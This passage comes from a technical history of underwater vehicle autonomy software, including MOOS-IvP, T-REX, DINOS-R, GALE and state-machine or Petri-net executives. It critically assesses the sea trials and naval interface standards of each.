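| August 2012 | Tuas, Singapore; STARFISH | Survey an area, and return to a simulated target | Completed | Tan and Chitre |

At Monterey the vehicles had a particular reason to need arbitration. Benjamin and Battle, in *Autonomous Control of an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Towing a Vector Sensor Array*, explain that a 100 m string of sensors trailed behind the vehicle and was thought not to tolerate sharp bends. A behavior for limiting turns averaged the vehicle's recent headings and gave low scores to any command too far from that average. The waypoint behavior could then choose among the remaining headings. For a speed *v*, an allowed change of heading *R* in degrees and an averaging time *T*, the tightest sustained turn has this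 radius:

> *r* = *v* / ((*R* / *T*) × π / 180)

A later example of the turn-limiting behavior used settings of 45 degrees and 20 seconds, which give a turn radius of about 38 m at 1.5 m/s. An operator could send these vehicles to a new area at any moment, and the behavior limited turns on whatever route followed. A script could also have avoided sharp turns, but only on routes planned before launch.

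The Monterey vehicles also slowed down periodically, because their own noise could prevent them from receiving acoustic messages, and signaled to the operators when the next quiet period was due. This made retasking more practical than in Kim's trials, which relied on a radio on a towed float.

At Pianosa in 2008, an AUV called Unicorn followed another, the Ocean Explorer, at a fixed bearing and distance. Unicorn predicted the Ocean Explorer's position from that vehicle's last report of its position, speed and heading. If the last report became too old, Unicorn circled until a new one arrived. Before putting the real vehicles in the water together, the team tested such maneuvers with simulated vehicles, which ran on computers aboard the ships and exchanged messages through real modems hung over the side.

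Benjamin and colleagues credit the simulations with much of the trial's success, but they also report mishaps from two causes. The first was simple human error in the settings, which could leave a vehicle configured differently from its simulated copy. The second was unintended conflict among behaviors, because there was no rigorous way to manage which ones were active. Benjamin and colleagues don't say how many mishaps occurred or how serious they were.

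The team responded to the conflicts by adding a hierarchy of modes to the helm. Simplified, the one for the Pianosa vehicles looked like this:

```
ALL STOP        no behaviors active
MISSION
  DEPLOY        obstacle and collision avoidance
    LOITER      circle at one place, at constant depth
    RACETRACK   go back and forth, with a choice of depth patterns
    TRAIL       follow another vehicle
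```

A behavior attached to DEPLOY also runs in LOITER, RACETRACK and TRAIL. A mission designer therefore needs to list obstacle avoidance only once and cannot forget it in one of the lower modes, the mistake that left the TRANSIT state unprotected in the earlier layered-control example. The helm re-evaluates the mode at the start of every cycle, before any behavior produces a score.

By 1993, MIT's older AUV laboratory had similarly added a set of states to layered control. MOOS-IvP had a better method of arbitration, but it too needed explicit modes once several vehicles were working together. Weighted scores can resolve conflicts between behaviors that should run at the same time, but they cannot determine whether a behavior should be running at all.

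To prevent errors in the settings, the MIT laboratory arranged its configuration files in a tree, with settings common to all vehicles at the top, those for AUVs or surface craft lower down, and each vehicle's own settings at the bottom. An engineer could correct a shared value once and keep the whole fleet consistent. Benjamin and colleagues write that the modes and the new configuration system helped eliminate many of the earlier mishaps in the next five or six field deployments. This is useful first-hand evidence, but without counts of missions and mishaps it is impossible to calculate how much the failure rate fell. The crews were also gaining experience over the same period, which may explain some of the improvement.

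In the Panama City trial, two vehicles circled a cylinder on the seabed at a distance of 80 m, with one 60 degrees ahead of the other. Each adjusted its speed using its own position and a prediction of the other's. At first the vehicles could not coordinate their start because their status messages had no field for it. The team added several lines to a text file that defined the messages, without changing any program code.

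Water about 20 m deep made communication difficult, especially beyond several hundred meters, though the vehicles were only 80 m apart, which probably helped. If they had lost contact for ten minutes, an error of 0.05 m/s in one vehicle's estimate of the other's speed would have shifted the angle between them by about 21 degrees. The vehicles therefore needed occasional messages to cooperate reliably, even though no operator was steering.

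Navigation error distorted the hexagon in the Charles River. The Iver2 had no instrument for measuring its speed through the water or over the bottom, so it estimated speed from how fast the propeller turned. The helm probably chose reasonable headings from a poor estimate of position. Eickstedt and Sideleau expected a Doppler velocity log to help, and had recently fitted one to another of their vehicles. Splitting the software between two computers does not reduce this kind of error, because both rely on the same estimate.

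STARFISH's early trial in Singapore's Pandan Reservoir was simpler still. The vehicle stayed at the surface and visited a few points, completing the course even though a water pump pushed it north and the GPS fix dropped out several times. The Tuas trials came after four years of development from the laboratory's 2008 software framework. There, the vehicle surveyed the outlet of a power station's cooling system through shifting currents with little overshoot.

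On another run at Tuas, a program simulated the detection of an object in the sonar data. The driver responsible for surveys planned a second pass, and the vehicle revisited the spot before going to the end point, apparently skipping the rest of the original survey. The run showed that one driver could interrupt and redirect another, but it did not test the harder decision of whether a faint sonar echo was worth the detour.

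By 2013, MIT and Bluefin were using the split to move software between vehicles quickly. Hydro International's *Open-source Backseat Driver Software Demonstrated* reports that fitting MOOS-IvP to the small Bluefin-9 took a few days of testing on a simulated computer, one day in the laboratory and two at sea. Marine Technology News' *Bluefin, MIT Demonstrate AUV Plug-n-Play Payload Autonomy* describes a version that ran on a tiny computer, which an operator could plug in where the data storage module usually went. The team later ran many of the same behaviors on the much larger Bluefin-21.

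The backseat driver split protects the vehicle well against crashed programs and unreasonable commands, which are likely errors in experimental software. Henrik Schmidt, who led the MIT laboratory, overstated this protection when he said the interface let his team try new behaviors "without posing a risk to the vehicle". The maker's limits can stop a dive that goes too deep, but none of the Iver2's listed safety rules detects an obstacle ahead, so a permitted heading at a permitted depth can still lead into a fishing net or another vessel.

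The trials support the backseat interface more strongly than they support weighted arbitration. Several groups used the interface to connect different executives to different vehicles and recovered the vehicles, but nobody in these accounts ran the same mission once with weighted scores and once with fixed priorities. The published accounts also mostly describe selected missions.

### How far ahead the helm looks

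MOOS-IvP can be criticized as rigid and short-sighted. Every second, the solver chooses one heading, speed and depth for that moment. The collision behavior looks 60 seconds ahead by default, or about 90 m of travel at 1.5 m/s. The weighted sum does not account for whether the vehicle will have enough battery for the last survey line, or whether it should do the tasks in a different order.

The helm is also rigid in that it reads the list of modes at launch, and the list stays the same for the whole mission. The vehicle can still enter and leave those modes in an order that nobody predicted.

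Benjamin and colleagues answer the first criticism by denying that behaviors only react. A behavior in the IvP Helm can remember past measurements, contain its own planning algorithm, or accept a plan from another program on the vehicle. Operators and other programs can also change a behavior's settings during a mission, such as its waypoints or speed. The helm can create a new collision-avoidance behavior for each ship that appears. *Huxley* cites MOOS-IvP as an example of a planning layer because it sits above Bluefin's controller and decides where the vehicle should go.

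This answers the objection that the design excludes planning, but someone would still have to write the planner and, as in the hybrid designs of the 1990s, make sure it was notified when the behaviors had departed from its plan. The trials at Monterey, Pianosa and Panama City tested adaptation over seconds and minutes, while people made most of the longer-term decisions.

### Why the split suited navies and vendors

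Eickstedt and Sideleau explain that many of the manufacturers' main customers surveyed oilfields and had little interest in vehicles that changed their own missions. The manufacturers therefore had little reason to develop software for adaptive missions, and competition encouraged them to keep their own code private. Naval and university researchers, however, wanted to test such missions on whatever vehicle was available. An interface let each side work without seeing the other's code.

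The backseat driver also saved researchers from rewriting their software for each new vehicle. Eickstedt and Sideleau estimated that over 90 percent of their code was the same on the Iver2, the Bluefin-21, the REMUS and Florida Atlantic University's Ocean Explorer, though this does not mean that a mission would work equally well on all four. Britain's Autosub vehicles also have a backseat option.

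The interface limits a manufacturer's responsibility. The manufacturer's controller can reject a dangerous command from a customer's program and bring the vehicle back if that program fails. A record of the messages should also help show which side caused an accident, although no interface can settle who is legally liable. The main attraction for a navy is that it can buy a hull from one company and autonomy software from another, and replace the software without replacing the hull.

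That only works if the vehicles' interfaces match. In 2006, ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, issued F2541, a guide to autonomy and control for unmanned undersea vehicles. Like other ASTM guides, F2541 offered information and options without prescribing one solution, and ASTM later withdrew it. In 2009, Eickstedt and Sideleau found that all four of their vehicle types had a backseat interface, but that each maker used its own message format and procedure for handing over control. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center was drafting a common standard, which it expected to finish by the end of that year.

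The problem remained almost a decade later. In 2018 PMS 406, the Navy's office for unmanned maritime vehicles, formed a team to develop the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA). Seapower (2019) reported that the aim was to standardize interfaces and reduce acquisition costs for both surface and undersea vehicles. The team had just published its first framework and planned separate documents for areas such as situational awareness and sensor control, so UMAA covers much more than heading, speed and depth.

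Slides from 2022 by the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) show that the Navy wanted to stop using a separate, indivisible block of autonomy software for each type of vehicle, with its own connections to the hull, the payload and the operator. It wanted common services with defined interfaces instead, and a laboratory where developers could test new software before it went to sea. Pete Small, who managed the program, told a conference in 2021 that the vehicles had to be "upgradeable and interoperable" from the first day (Taylor, 2021).

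According to PEO USC (2024), a presentation from the Navy office responsible for unmanned vehicles and small warships, UMAA applies to software on board, including software that lets vehicles cooperate. A separate project covers the operator's controls. Under UMAA, programs exchange data through the Data Distribution Service, an international standard in which, as in MOOS, one program publishes information and others subscribe to it.

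In about 2022, a NAVSEA notice restricted the documents for UMAA, the common interface, to the Defense Department and its contractors, which would have excluded many of the university groups that had developed the backseat driver. The US defense act for fiscal year 2025 pushed the Navy toward wider participation. Its Section 1031, reproduced in AGORA's *Requirements for the unmanned maritime autonomy architecture*, gave the Navy until June 2025, 180 days after the act passed, to provide a forum and resources for industry to take part. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* describes a ready-made hardware and software connection to UMAA for small surface craft with cheap, open-source controllers.

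UMAA, like the serial cable on the Iver2, leaves open how the executive makes its decisions. A planner, a set of weighted behaviors or a script could comply with it. That makes it possible to compare all three on the same vehicle and course, with the same underlying safety rules, which the surveys of the 1990s did not do.

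## Sea trials of onboard planners

There is little evidence of how well the naval planners of the 1980s and 1990s made decisions in open water, but there is much more for MBARI's T-REX, the Teleo-Reactive Executive. By 2008 the institute's engineers were running it on an AUV in Monterey Bay to sample plumes, fronts and other moving features, whose locations can't be known by someone writing a script the day before. T-REX kept the vehicle's existing behaviors but replaced the script that determined which one ran next.

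### How T-REX planned

Planning ten hours of work can take minutes, but a water sampler may need a decision within a second. T-REX therefore divided the planning among modules called reactors. Each had its own subject, its own limit on how far ahead it looked and its own deadline for producing a plan:

| Reactor | Job | Looks ahead | Time allowed for planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | Chooses goals and their order | Whole mission | Minutes, if necessary |
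| Navigator | Plans dives, legs and surfacings | About a minute | 1 second |
| Science Operator | Requests changes of survey pattern | About a minute | 1 second |
| Executive | Passes commands to the behaviors | Not at all | None |

The reactor called the Executive did no planning, so it was only a small part of what this history calls a mission executive.

Reactors shared information through timelines. A timeline holds the past, present and planned future of one variable, such as the vehicle's position or its current command. It consists of tokens, each of which gives a value and the times when that value starts and ends. Part of a plan might look like this, with times in seconds:

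```
PATH      go to South node     from 10 until arrival
COMMAND   descend              starts at 10, ends between 60 and 65
          drive to South node  starts when the descent ends
```

The plan leaves the end time of the descent open because nobody can predict it to the second. Other reactors can request goals on a timeline, but only the reactor that owns it controls what goes there, and each timeline has one owner.

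At sea T-REX's clock ticked once a second. In each tick the software did three things:

1. It updated every timeline with the latest observations, until all the reactors agreed about the present.
2. It sent out any goals that had come due.
3. It spent the rest of the second planning, in small steps.

A reactor that had not finished planning in one tick continued in the next, starting from the updated timelines. The plan therefore stayed current with the vehicle's state even when a reactor took many seconds to plan.

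When an observation contradicted the plan, T-REX used the observation. For example, the Navigator's plan might place the vehicle within 0.3 m of the surface for a GPS fix. If the measured depth was 1 m, T-REX discarded the expected value, and the Navigator might have to reject its plan and find another. T-REX checked its expected values every second, while the simple executive in the battery example near the start of this history checked an action's needs only before the action began.

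If no new observation arrived, a reactor normally treated the last value as current. This saved computation, but it made a sensor that had stopped reporting look like one with a steady reading, so something else had to detect the failure.

Goals also had to arrive at the right moment. T-REX sent a goal to another reactor as soon as the goal's possible start time fell within this window:

> dispatch window = from τ + λ to τ + λ + π

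Here τ is the present time, λ is the longest the receiving reactor may take to plan, and π is how far ahead it plans. For the Navigator, λ was about 1 second and π about 60. At τ = 500, its window ran from 501 to 561. A survey leg that could not start before 600 would stay with the Mission Manager until τ = 539, when the window reached 600. The Navigator would ignore the leg if it arrived earlier, and might not finish planning in time if it arrived after τ = 599.

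For the Executive, both λ and π were zero, so its window covered only the present second and it sent each command only when it was due. In the plan above, a vehicle still descending at 60 would keep descending, and the drive to the South node would start when the descent ended. If the descent lasted beyond 65, it would violate the plan and the Navigator would have to replan. Someone therefore had to choose a sensible range for the descent, which is much the same problem as choosing a timeout for Phoenix.

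### Trials in Monterey Bay

The vehicle's main computer, running at 244 MHz, controlled the behaviors, and a second computer with a 367 MHz processor ran T-REX. The engineers tried their missions in a simulator first, then worked from MBARI's ship *Zephyr*.

In one trial, the vehicle had to travel to a point called the South node while surfacing every 100 seconds and staying up for at least 40 seconds. This split the straight run into short dives. After each dive, the Navigator compared the distance covered with the distance to the target and added another leg to make up the difference. When a GPS fix came quickly, the planner filled the rest of the 40 seconds with an idle step.

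On a longer mission, the vehicle had to visit the West node and then the North node. It reached the West node with time to spare before its next surfacing, so T-REX started it toward the North node at once. A layered controller with a list of waypoints and a surfacing timer would have done the same, because the timer interrupts whichever leg is under way. MBARI's engineers therefore overstated the case when they wrote that a script prepared in advance could not have used such an opportunity. They had deliberately chosen routine missions, which showed that a planner could keep up with a real vehicle on a modest computer, but not that the job needed a planner.

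Later trials came closer to the original purpose. *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, by McGann, Py and colleagues, describes two surveys with MBARI's Dorado AUV. In one, the vehicle looked for a thin layer of suspended sediment over Monterey Canyon, and in the other, for a plume of water flowing out of the Elkhorn Slough estuary. It had to recognize each feature, take water samples inside it, and change the spacing of its survey lines according to what it found.

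T-REX recognized the features with a hidden Markov model, a method for estimating something unseen from a series of imperfect readings. Here the unseen thing was whether the vehicle was inside the feature. Each new reading updated the probability:

> P(in now) = *a* × P(reading if in) × [P(staying in) × P(in before) + P(entering) × P(out before)]

The factor *a* makes the probabilities of being inside and outside add up to 1. Suppose the probability of being inside starts at 20 percent, the vehicle has a 10 percent chance of crossing the boundary between readings, and a cloudy reading is eight times as likely inside as outside. One cloudy reading raises the probability of being inside to 74 percent, and a second raises it to 95 percent. A single bad reading is therefore less likely to waste a sample.

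In the sediment survey, T-REX issued 188 commands in four hours. On both surveys it sampled only within the feature. McGann and colleagues argue that an operator would otherwise have had to specify every command beforehand, without knowing where the feature would be.

The processor figures suggest that planning contributed little to the adaptation. With 28 timelines in three reactors, the load peaked at 25 percent, mostly from updating the timelines and checking the conditions for sampling. Planning used less than 1 percent of the processor on average, and none 90 percent of the time. McGann and colleagues take this as evidence that flexible plans seldom need replacing. But the vehicle decided when to sample by a fixed rule, which fired when the probability was high and other conditions, such as distance from earlier samples, were met. The planner then chose a container and scheduled the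 action. A state machine could have applied the same rule. A planner is more useful for working out whether closer survey lines will still fit into the time left, but the trials did not measure that benefit separately.

Kanna Rajan, one of T-REX's developers, listed further uses of the system around October 2010. A scientist on shore had used a desktop computer to direct the vehicle to temperature fronts. The vehicle had also surveyed the water around a drifting instrument, generating all its own waypoints as the survey pattern moved with the drifter. Rajan called T-REX operational and believed it was the first such system in marine robotics. *Towards deliberative control in marine robotics* (Rajan, Py and Barreiro, 2012) described it as in regular operational use at MBARI.

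### The spacecraft connection

T-REX owed much to Remote Agent, software that NASA tested on its Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. Rajan had worked on Remote Agent before T-REX. A distant spacecraft, like a submerged vehicle, cannot wait for a person to solve every problem. *Advancing Multi-Vehicle Deployments in Oceanographic Field Experiments* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues) traces T-REX's planning engine, EUROPA, to the planner used on Deep Space 1. Another version helped people on Earth plan the work of the Mars rovers that NASA launched in 2003.

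MBARI's team also learned from Remote Agent's difficulties. Remote Agent had three main components, each with its own model of the spacecraft, and McGann and colleagues report that this made design and integration hard. T-REX used one model throughout, and each reactor worked with part of it. Remote Agent estimated the spacecraft's condition to detect faults and replan around them, while T-REX used the same kind of reasoning in the Monterey surveys to find interesting water.

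Brian Williams, a professor at MIT, adapted another part of Remote Agent for use at sea. He was at NASA's Ames Research Center when the agency lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, and afterward developed software that could diagnose and repair faults without help from Earth. NASA tested it on Deep Space 1. At MIT, his group built a planner called Enterprise, after the starship in *Star Trek*. Its "captain" chose where and when to explore, its "navigator" found a route, and its "engineer" diagnosed faults. Enterprise could drop or reorder goals when something went wrong.

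The group tested Enterprise on an underwater glider during a three-week cruise off western Australia with the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution and others. A glider moves without a propeller by changing its buoyancy to sink and rise, while its wings turn some of that movement into forward motion. The glider had to avoid several other vehicles working in the area. According to MIT's account of the cruise, when another vehicle took longer than expected in one place, the glider stayed where it was for longer and rearranged its priorities.

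That is a harder planning problem than reaching the South node, because a delay to one vehicle changed the best schedule for another. But the account is a university news article that omits the number of missions and replans, and whether Enterprise ran on the glider or on the ship. Williams said the aim was for the vehicles to replan "alone, without human support". A glider surfaces regularly and can then receive orders by satellite, so software on the ship could also have done this without a human planner. News of the other vehicle's delay would also have had to reach the glider somehow.

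As with the spread of layered control, MBARI and MIT did not choose planners entirely independently, since their projects both grew out of Remote Agent and involved people who had worked on it.

### Planning from shore, on board, and both

The University of Porto tried putting the planner in three different places. Pinto (2017), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning of Networked Vehicle Systems*, describes a trial of each:

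| Where the planner ran | Trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the base station | Three AUVs search a harbor and inspect objects on the bottom | The vehicles cannot revise their plans |
| On the vehicle, using T-REX | AUVs survey the water around ocean sunfish | Operators may not know what a submerged vehicle has decided |
| On a ship, with T-REX on the vehicles | Two AUVs survey around whale sightings | Reports reach the ship late or not at all |

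In the harbor trial at Leixões, an operator marked areas on a map and picked a sensor for each, and a planner called LPG-TD assigned the jobs to vehicles. It accounted for which vehicles carried the right sensor, how long each job would take, and whether the battery would last. If the quickest vehicle for a side-scan sonar job lacked the charge, the planner could assign the job to another. If no vehicle had enough charge, the planner returned no plan and the operator had to reduce the request.

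The three vehicles first mapped the bottom. People searched the sonar images for suspicious objects, and the planner then sent the vehicles back for a closer look. Pinto compared the planned durations with the actual ones. Assuming the figures are in seconds, timed actions such as sampling were mostly off by less than 10 seconds on average, moves by 40 to 60, and surveys by 23 to 108.

Currents and an uneven bottom explain some of the delay, but the vehicles' software also made them surface for a GPS fix after each move, a step the planner's model left out. The delays did no harm in the harbor because the vehicles did not have to meet. If each of ten moves ran 48 seconds late, a vehicle would arrive eight minutes late for a rendezvous. With no planner on board, it would keep following the old plan.

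For the sunfish trial, Porto installed T-REX on a second computer in its small AUVs. T-REX steered through a backseat interface and paused whenever an operator ordered a scripted plan, which took precedence. The team added a reactor that monitored the others and triggered an abort if one stopped running. A program that has gone silent can look like one that is running steadily, and this check addressed that problem at least when the program had terminated.

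Researchers fitted satellite tags to 20 small sunfish, and 15 of the tags occasionally reported positions. When a fish surfaced, an operator could select its position and send the vehicle a survey goal by WiFi or satellite. T-REX then planned a square around that point, with dives between the corners and a GPS fix at each one. A goal is much shorter than a list of waypoints, which helps when a satellite message holds only about 250 bytes. Pinto shows one such survey around a real sunfish position, but calls the onboard planner "still a proof-of-concept" because its models were simple and suited only to the open sea.

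In July 2015, the third version, EUROPtus, ran on a Portuguese navy ship in the Azores, where scientists wanted to study the water in which sperm whales feed. Small drones flew from the ship to search for whales. When a person spotted a whale on the video and marked it, an operator could pass its position to EUROPtus. EUROPtus sent survey goals to two AUVs, and T-REX on each vehicle planned the details. One vehicle swam around an 800 m square while the other went twice around a 400 m square inside it, so that both finished after about 50 minutes.

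T-REX treats observations as describing the present, which works when the sensors are on the same vehicle. EUROPtus often received observations long after they were made. Ferreira and colleagues therefore let it insert an observation into the past and revise everything that depended on it. EUROPtus also delayed each action until it had evidence that the action's conditions were met. It ordered a survey only if both vehicles were idle and the whale sighting was no more than 30 minutes old.

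Ferreira and colleagues list EUROPtus's passive waiting for vehicle reports as a shortcoming. Suppose a drone spots a whale at 10:30 and EUROPtus plans a survey for 10:55. One vehicle finishes its previous job at 10:52, but its report does not arrive until 11:10, so EUROPtus waits. EUROPtus then records that the vehicle has been free since 10:52, but the sighting is now 40 minutes old, and the planner has to request another drone flight. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the planner should request the missing information from the vehicle or an operator.

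Even a sighting that passes the 30-minute test can be out of date. A whale swimming steadily at 1 m/s would leave the larger square in about seven minutes. The survey still measures the water where the whale surfaced, which was much of what the scientists wanted, but it does not track the whale.

On July 19 the two vehicles completed two surveys in a row around whale positions. Some messages had wrong timestamps, which made EUROPtus backtrack about 700 steps in its search, but it recovered in less than three seconds. This was a useful test because nobody had staged the error. The planner kept its entire search history, so it could slow down the longer it ran.

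Pinto considers central planning very effective for mapping a fixed area with good communications, and prefers onboard planning where vehicles lose contact or conditions change. The reasoning is sound, but the trials did not test it directly because central and onboard planning were used on different missions. People also remained important throughout the trials. In the Azores, for example, they flew the drones, identified the whales and chose which sightings to pursue.

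### What became of T-REX

By 2025 T-REX had apparently fallen out of use. In *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy*, Thierauf (2025), an engineer at Woods Hole, wrote that only a small group had used T-REX because it required specialized knowledge, particularly of NDDL, the language in which engineers wrote its models, and that "as such it is no longer maintained."

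The developers' own accounts support part of this. Rajan had already called T-REX "non-trivial to use" in 2010, while offering it as open-source software. An engineer using NDDL describes how tokens must relate to each other. For the vehicle to be at a place, for example, a trip to that place must have just ended and the measured position must match. One rule is easy to follow, but the engineer has to consider how dozens of them will combine.

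T-REX was also used more widely than Thierauf's remark suggests. Rajan reported that it had coordinated planners on a household robot and was part of a European Space Agency rover project. Pinto wrote that researchers outside Porto had used the university's version, and that one of the university's AUVs had recently used it to measure water temperatures around icebergs near Svalbard. But Rajan and Frédéric Py, another of the original developers, worked with Porto on these projects, so Porto's engineers did not have to learn T-REX from the manual. Their success does not show that engineers without such help could have learned it that way.

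It is less certain that the difficulty of NDDL ended maintenance of T-REX. By the time of the Azores paper, Rajan and Py both listed affiliations outside MBARI, and software often declines when its authors move on. MBARI had also chosen a simpler script for its long-range vehicle, Tethys. Thierauf does not attribute the decline to any failure at sea. Thierauf also gives no date for the end of maintenance and credits the T-REX design mostly to the wrong people, so this source is better evidence of how T-REX looked to an engineer choosing software in 2025 than of its history.

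### Sentry dive 768

Thierauf's alternative, DINOS-R, is a planner for Sentry, a deep-diving AUV that Woods Hole operates for visiting scientists. Sentry's older controller follows a fixed list of steps, and adaptive surveys had needed special programs. In November 2021, for example, researchers sent Sentry along trajectories planned to map hydrothermal plumes in the Gulf of California (Cowing, *Away Team Droid Tech*, 2024). DINOS-R is meant to handle adaptive surveys, ordinary surveys and changes of goal in one system.

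Like T-REX, DINOS-R plans from a model of what each behavior needs and changes, but engineers write that model in Python. DINOS-R plans with names such as "zone_a" and looks up the coordinates when a behavior needs them, so an operator can move the zone without rewriting the plan.

While Sentry worked with its old controller in early March 2025, Thierauf ran DINOS-R on simulated copies of the same missions and compared the results. DINOS-R then took over for dive 768, launched from the research ship *Atlantis*. The main part of its goal was:

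```
did_survey(zone_a) AND at_depth(surface)
```

Sentry also had to have dropped all its weights by the end. The planner worked out the right steps in the right order and generated a track covering the whole zone. The dive differed from that plan in several ways:

| Step in the generated plan | What happened on the dive |
|---|---|
| Descend | Sentry descended |
| Calibrate the magnetometer | The team inserted a plan without this step |
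| Follow the generated survey track | Sentry followed a track from an earlier dive |
| Ascend | Sentry prepared for recovery early, after a new goal arrived by sound |

To make the dive safer and more predictable, the team swapped the track before launch, while the vehicle was switched on and ready. This was sensible with an expensive vehicle, and it showed that operators could replace part of a plan without restarting the system. But it also removed the part of the plan that had taken the most computing, and at depth Sentry mostly followed a route that had already worked.

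The dive exposed a problem with coordinate frames, the reference points and directions from which software measures position. Two programs that use different frames can assign the same coordinates to different places. Thierauf traces the problem to central behaviors that the team had rewritten, and considers it irrelevant to the architecture. But it does matter when deciding whether to replace an old controller, because a new one often comes with new versions of code that had worked for years. A planner that refers to places by name is also unlikely to detect the error, since "survey zone_a" is a valid step wherever zone_a is. The simulations before the dive had evidently not revealed it either.

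About 30 minutes before the survey was due to end, the team sent an acoustic message to Sentry, still at depth, giving it a new goal of being ready for recovery without specifying the steps. DINOS-R produced a new sequence: drop the weights, turn the thrusters and wait. Recovery went normally. This was an easy test of the planner because an abort behavior already existed. Asking for a second survey zone, with limited time and battery, would have been a better test.

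Thierauf concluded that a symbolic planner could match handmade plans on Sentry and extend the vehicle's abilities. One dive can reveal a fault, as this one did, but a single success is compatible at 95 percent confidence with a failure rate of up to 95 percent, by the formula used earlier for service records. The same limit applies to the glider trial off Australia and to any one survey around a sunfish. T-REX's trials and regular use at MBARI are stronger evidence of reliability, because a system that often failed would probably not have stayed in use.

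### Planning ashore for gliders

The longest trial of repeated planning was of GALE, a system that steered gliders on three deployments in the North Sea between May and October 2025 (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*). The planner ran on a server ashore and sent instructions by satellite each time a glider surfaced. The glider's own software carried out the dives. The trial therefore tested the planning but not whether a planner could run on board.

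The gliders traveled back and forth between two points. Normally a glider steers straight toward its next point and corrects its heading at each surfacing, which ignores what the current will do next. A glider moving at 0.3 m/s across a steady current of 0.15 m/s would drift about 2.2 km off course in a four-hour dive unless it aimed 30 degrees into the current. But a smaller correction may be better if the tide is about to turn.

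GALE had 5 to 10 minutes to choose a heading while the glider floated at the surface and uploaded its data. The planner tried different headings in a simulator that added random errors to ocean current forecasts, then tried further dives from each place where the glider might surface. It ran more trials on the headings that looked fastest. Eight copies of the search ran in parallel, each with 5,000 or 10,000 trials, and voted on the next heading.

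Darvariu and colleagues compared the planner with straight-line steering, also under GALE's control:

| Deployment | Crossings completed | Mean time, straight / planner | Mean distance, straight / planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office glider | 41 | 23.1 / 22.7 hours | 22.6 / 20.5 km |
| North of a wind farm | 20 | 40.4 / 28.9 hours | 49.1 / 38.4 km |
| South of a wind farm | 23 | 21.4 / 26.8 hours | 29.3 / 33.0 km |

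The planner did better in two deployments and worse in the third. Darvariu and colleagues call its averages in the third "slightly worse", but the crossings took 25 percent longer. They compared three measures in each of the three deployments, and only the shorter distance for the Met Office glider was statistically significant (*p* = 0.041). If the planner had no effect and the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 would be 37 percent. The real chance is lower because the measures are closely related, but the result is not strong evidence that the planner helped.

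The methods also faced different conditions. The Met Office glider switched between them after every round trip, which made the comparison reasonably fair. Near the wind farm, operational concerns meant each method controlled the gliders for long separate periods, so a change in weather or tides could have favored one of them.

In simulation the planner was faster in all nine scenarios, each repeated 1,000 times. But every simulated message arrived, and the currents matched the forecasts well. The planner was also apparently tested in the same simulator it used to make its plans. The results show that the search works when conditions at sea match the model. Darvariu and colleagues present the field results as support for the simulations rather than as proof on their own.

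The study gives much better evidence that such a system can keep running. The gliders made 640 dives and covered just over 1,000 km in about 91 glider-days, although straight-line steering accounted for a large share of that. The team had introduced GALE gradually. At first, it produced instructions that no glider received. Pilots then checked its instructions and sent them by hand. Later, GALE worked alone during office hours, and finally it took over day and night.

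Some of the reliability came from simple rules around the planner. Near the wind farm, the gliders risked drifting into the turbines or shipping lanes. If a glider surfaced outside a set boundary, GALE overrode the planner and directed the glider toward the middle of the safe area. This happened at 27 surfacings, or 20 percent, in the northern deployment and at four in the southern one.

Communication caused the most awkward problem. In early tests about 89 percent of instruction transfers succeeded, with more failures in bad weather. GALE therefore sent backup waypoints that covered roughly a day. Even so, a glider that missed an update could turn around toward an old waypoint. Missed updates were a bigger problem for the planner than for straight-line steering, because the planner often aimed the glider away from the destination to allow for a current that might since have changed.

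## Sea trials of state machines, Petri nets and behavior trees

T-REX and DINOS-R planned their next steps during the mission. Other groups wanted every step, and every way out of it, written down before launch so that a person or a program could check it. Carvalho (2022), in *Coordination Control of a Robotic Lander*, considered software to have failed if it reached a state it could not leave, which can lead to the loss of a vehicle on the seabed.

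State machines, Petri nets and behavior trees all make the order of a mission explicit. A state machine lists the transitions out of each state. A Petri net also shows which activities can run at the same time and what each is waiting for. A behavior tree arranges tasks and conditions by priority.

### Exits in a flat state machine

A flat state machine does not group its states, so the author has to write the exits from each one separately. For *n* states:

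> possible transitions = *n*(*n* − 1)

*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, by Sprague and colleagues in Stockholm and at Britain's National Oceanography Centre, describes a typical deployment with six phases: moving away from the ship, diving, a main survey, an alternative survey, recovery and abort. Six states have 30 possible transitions, and a seventh would bring the number to 42. Most of these transitions, such as going from recovery back to the survey, make no sense, so a state machine's author writes far fewer. But each omission should be deliberate. In the survey example near the start of this history, DIVE had no low-battery exit because the state machine's author had overlooked it.

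Many of the exits from a state are for emergencies. Sprague and colleagues list five faults that should end a mission: going too deep, coming too close to the bottom, a leak, a stuck propeller and a stuck actuator. If each of the five normal phases needs an exit for each fault, the state machine needs 25 of these exits. A hierarchical state machine puts the five phases inside one larger state and attaches the exits to that state, so it needs only five. Carvalho chose this kind of machine for Turtle, a vehicle that lands on the seabed and stays there, after comparing it with behavior trees and Petri nets. The tests were three simulated missions, one of them a low-battery emergency.

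A single flat state machine grows faster when activities are simultaneous, because it needs a state for each combination of their conditions. If a survey has three stages, the sonar can be off, on or faulty, and the modem can be idle or sending, the machine needs 18 states and has 306 possible transitions.

### Petri nets on MARIUS

A Petri net handles the same situation with eight places. Each place represents a condition, such as "sonar on", and a mark in it means the condition holds. Transitions link the places. A transition can fire when every place leading into it contains a mark. When it fires, it removes those marks and puts one in each place it leads to. Several places can hold marks at once, so the designer does not have to list every combination of conditions.

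In 1994 the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon began developing a Petri-net executive for MARIUS, an AUV for coastal oceanography. *Mission control of the Marius autonomous underwater vehicle* (Oliveira, Pascoal and colleagues, 1998) calls the executive's basic unit a vehicle primitive. Each primitive carried out one elementary operation, such as holding a heading, by coordinating several lower-level tasks, such as reading the motion sensors and moving the fins. Engineers chained primitives into procedures, such as following a straight path at a fixed depth for a set time, and a mission program ran the procedures.

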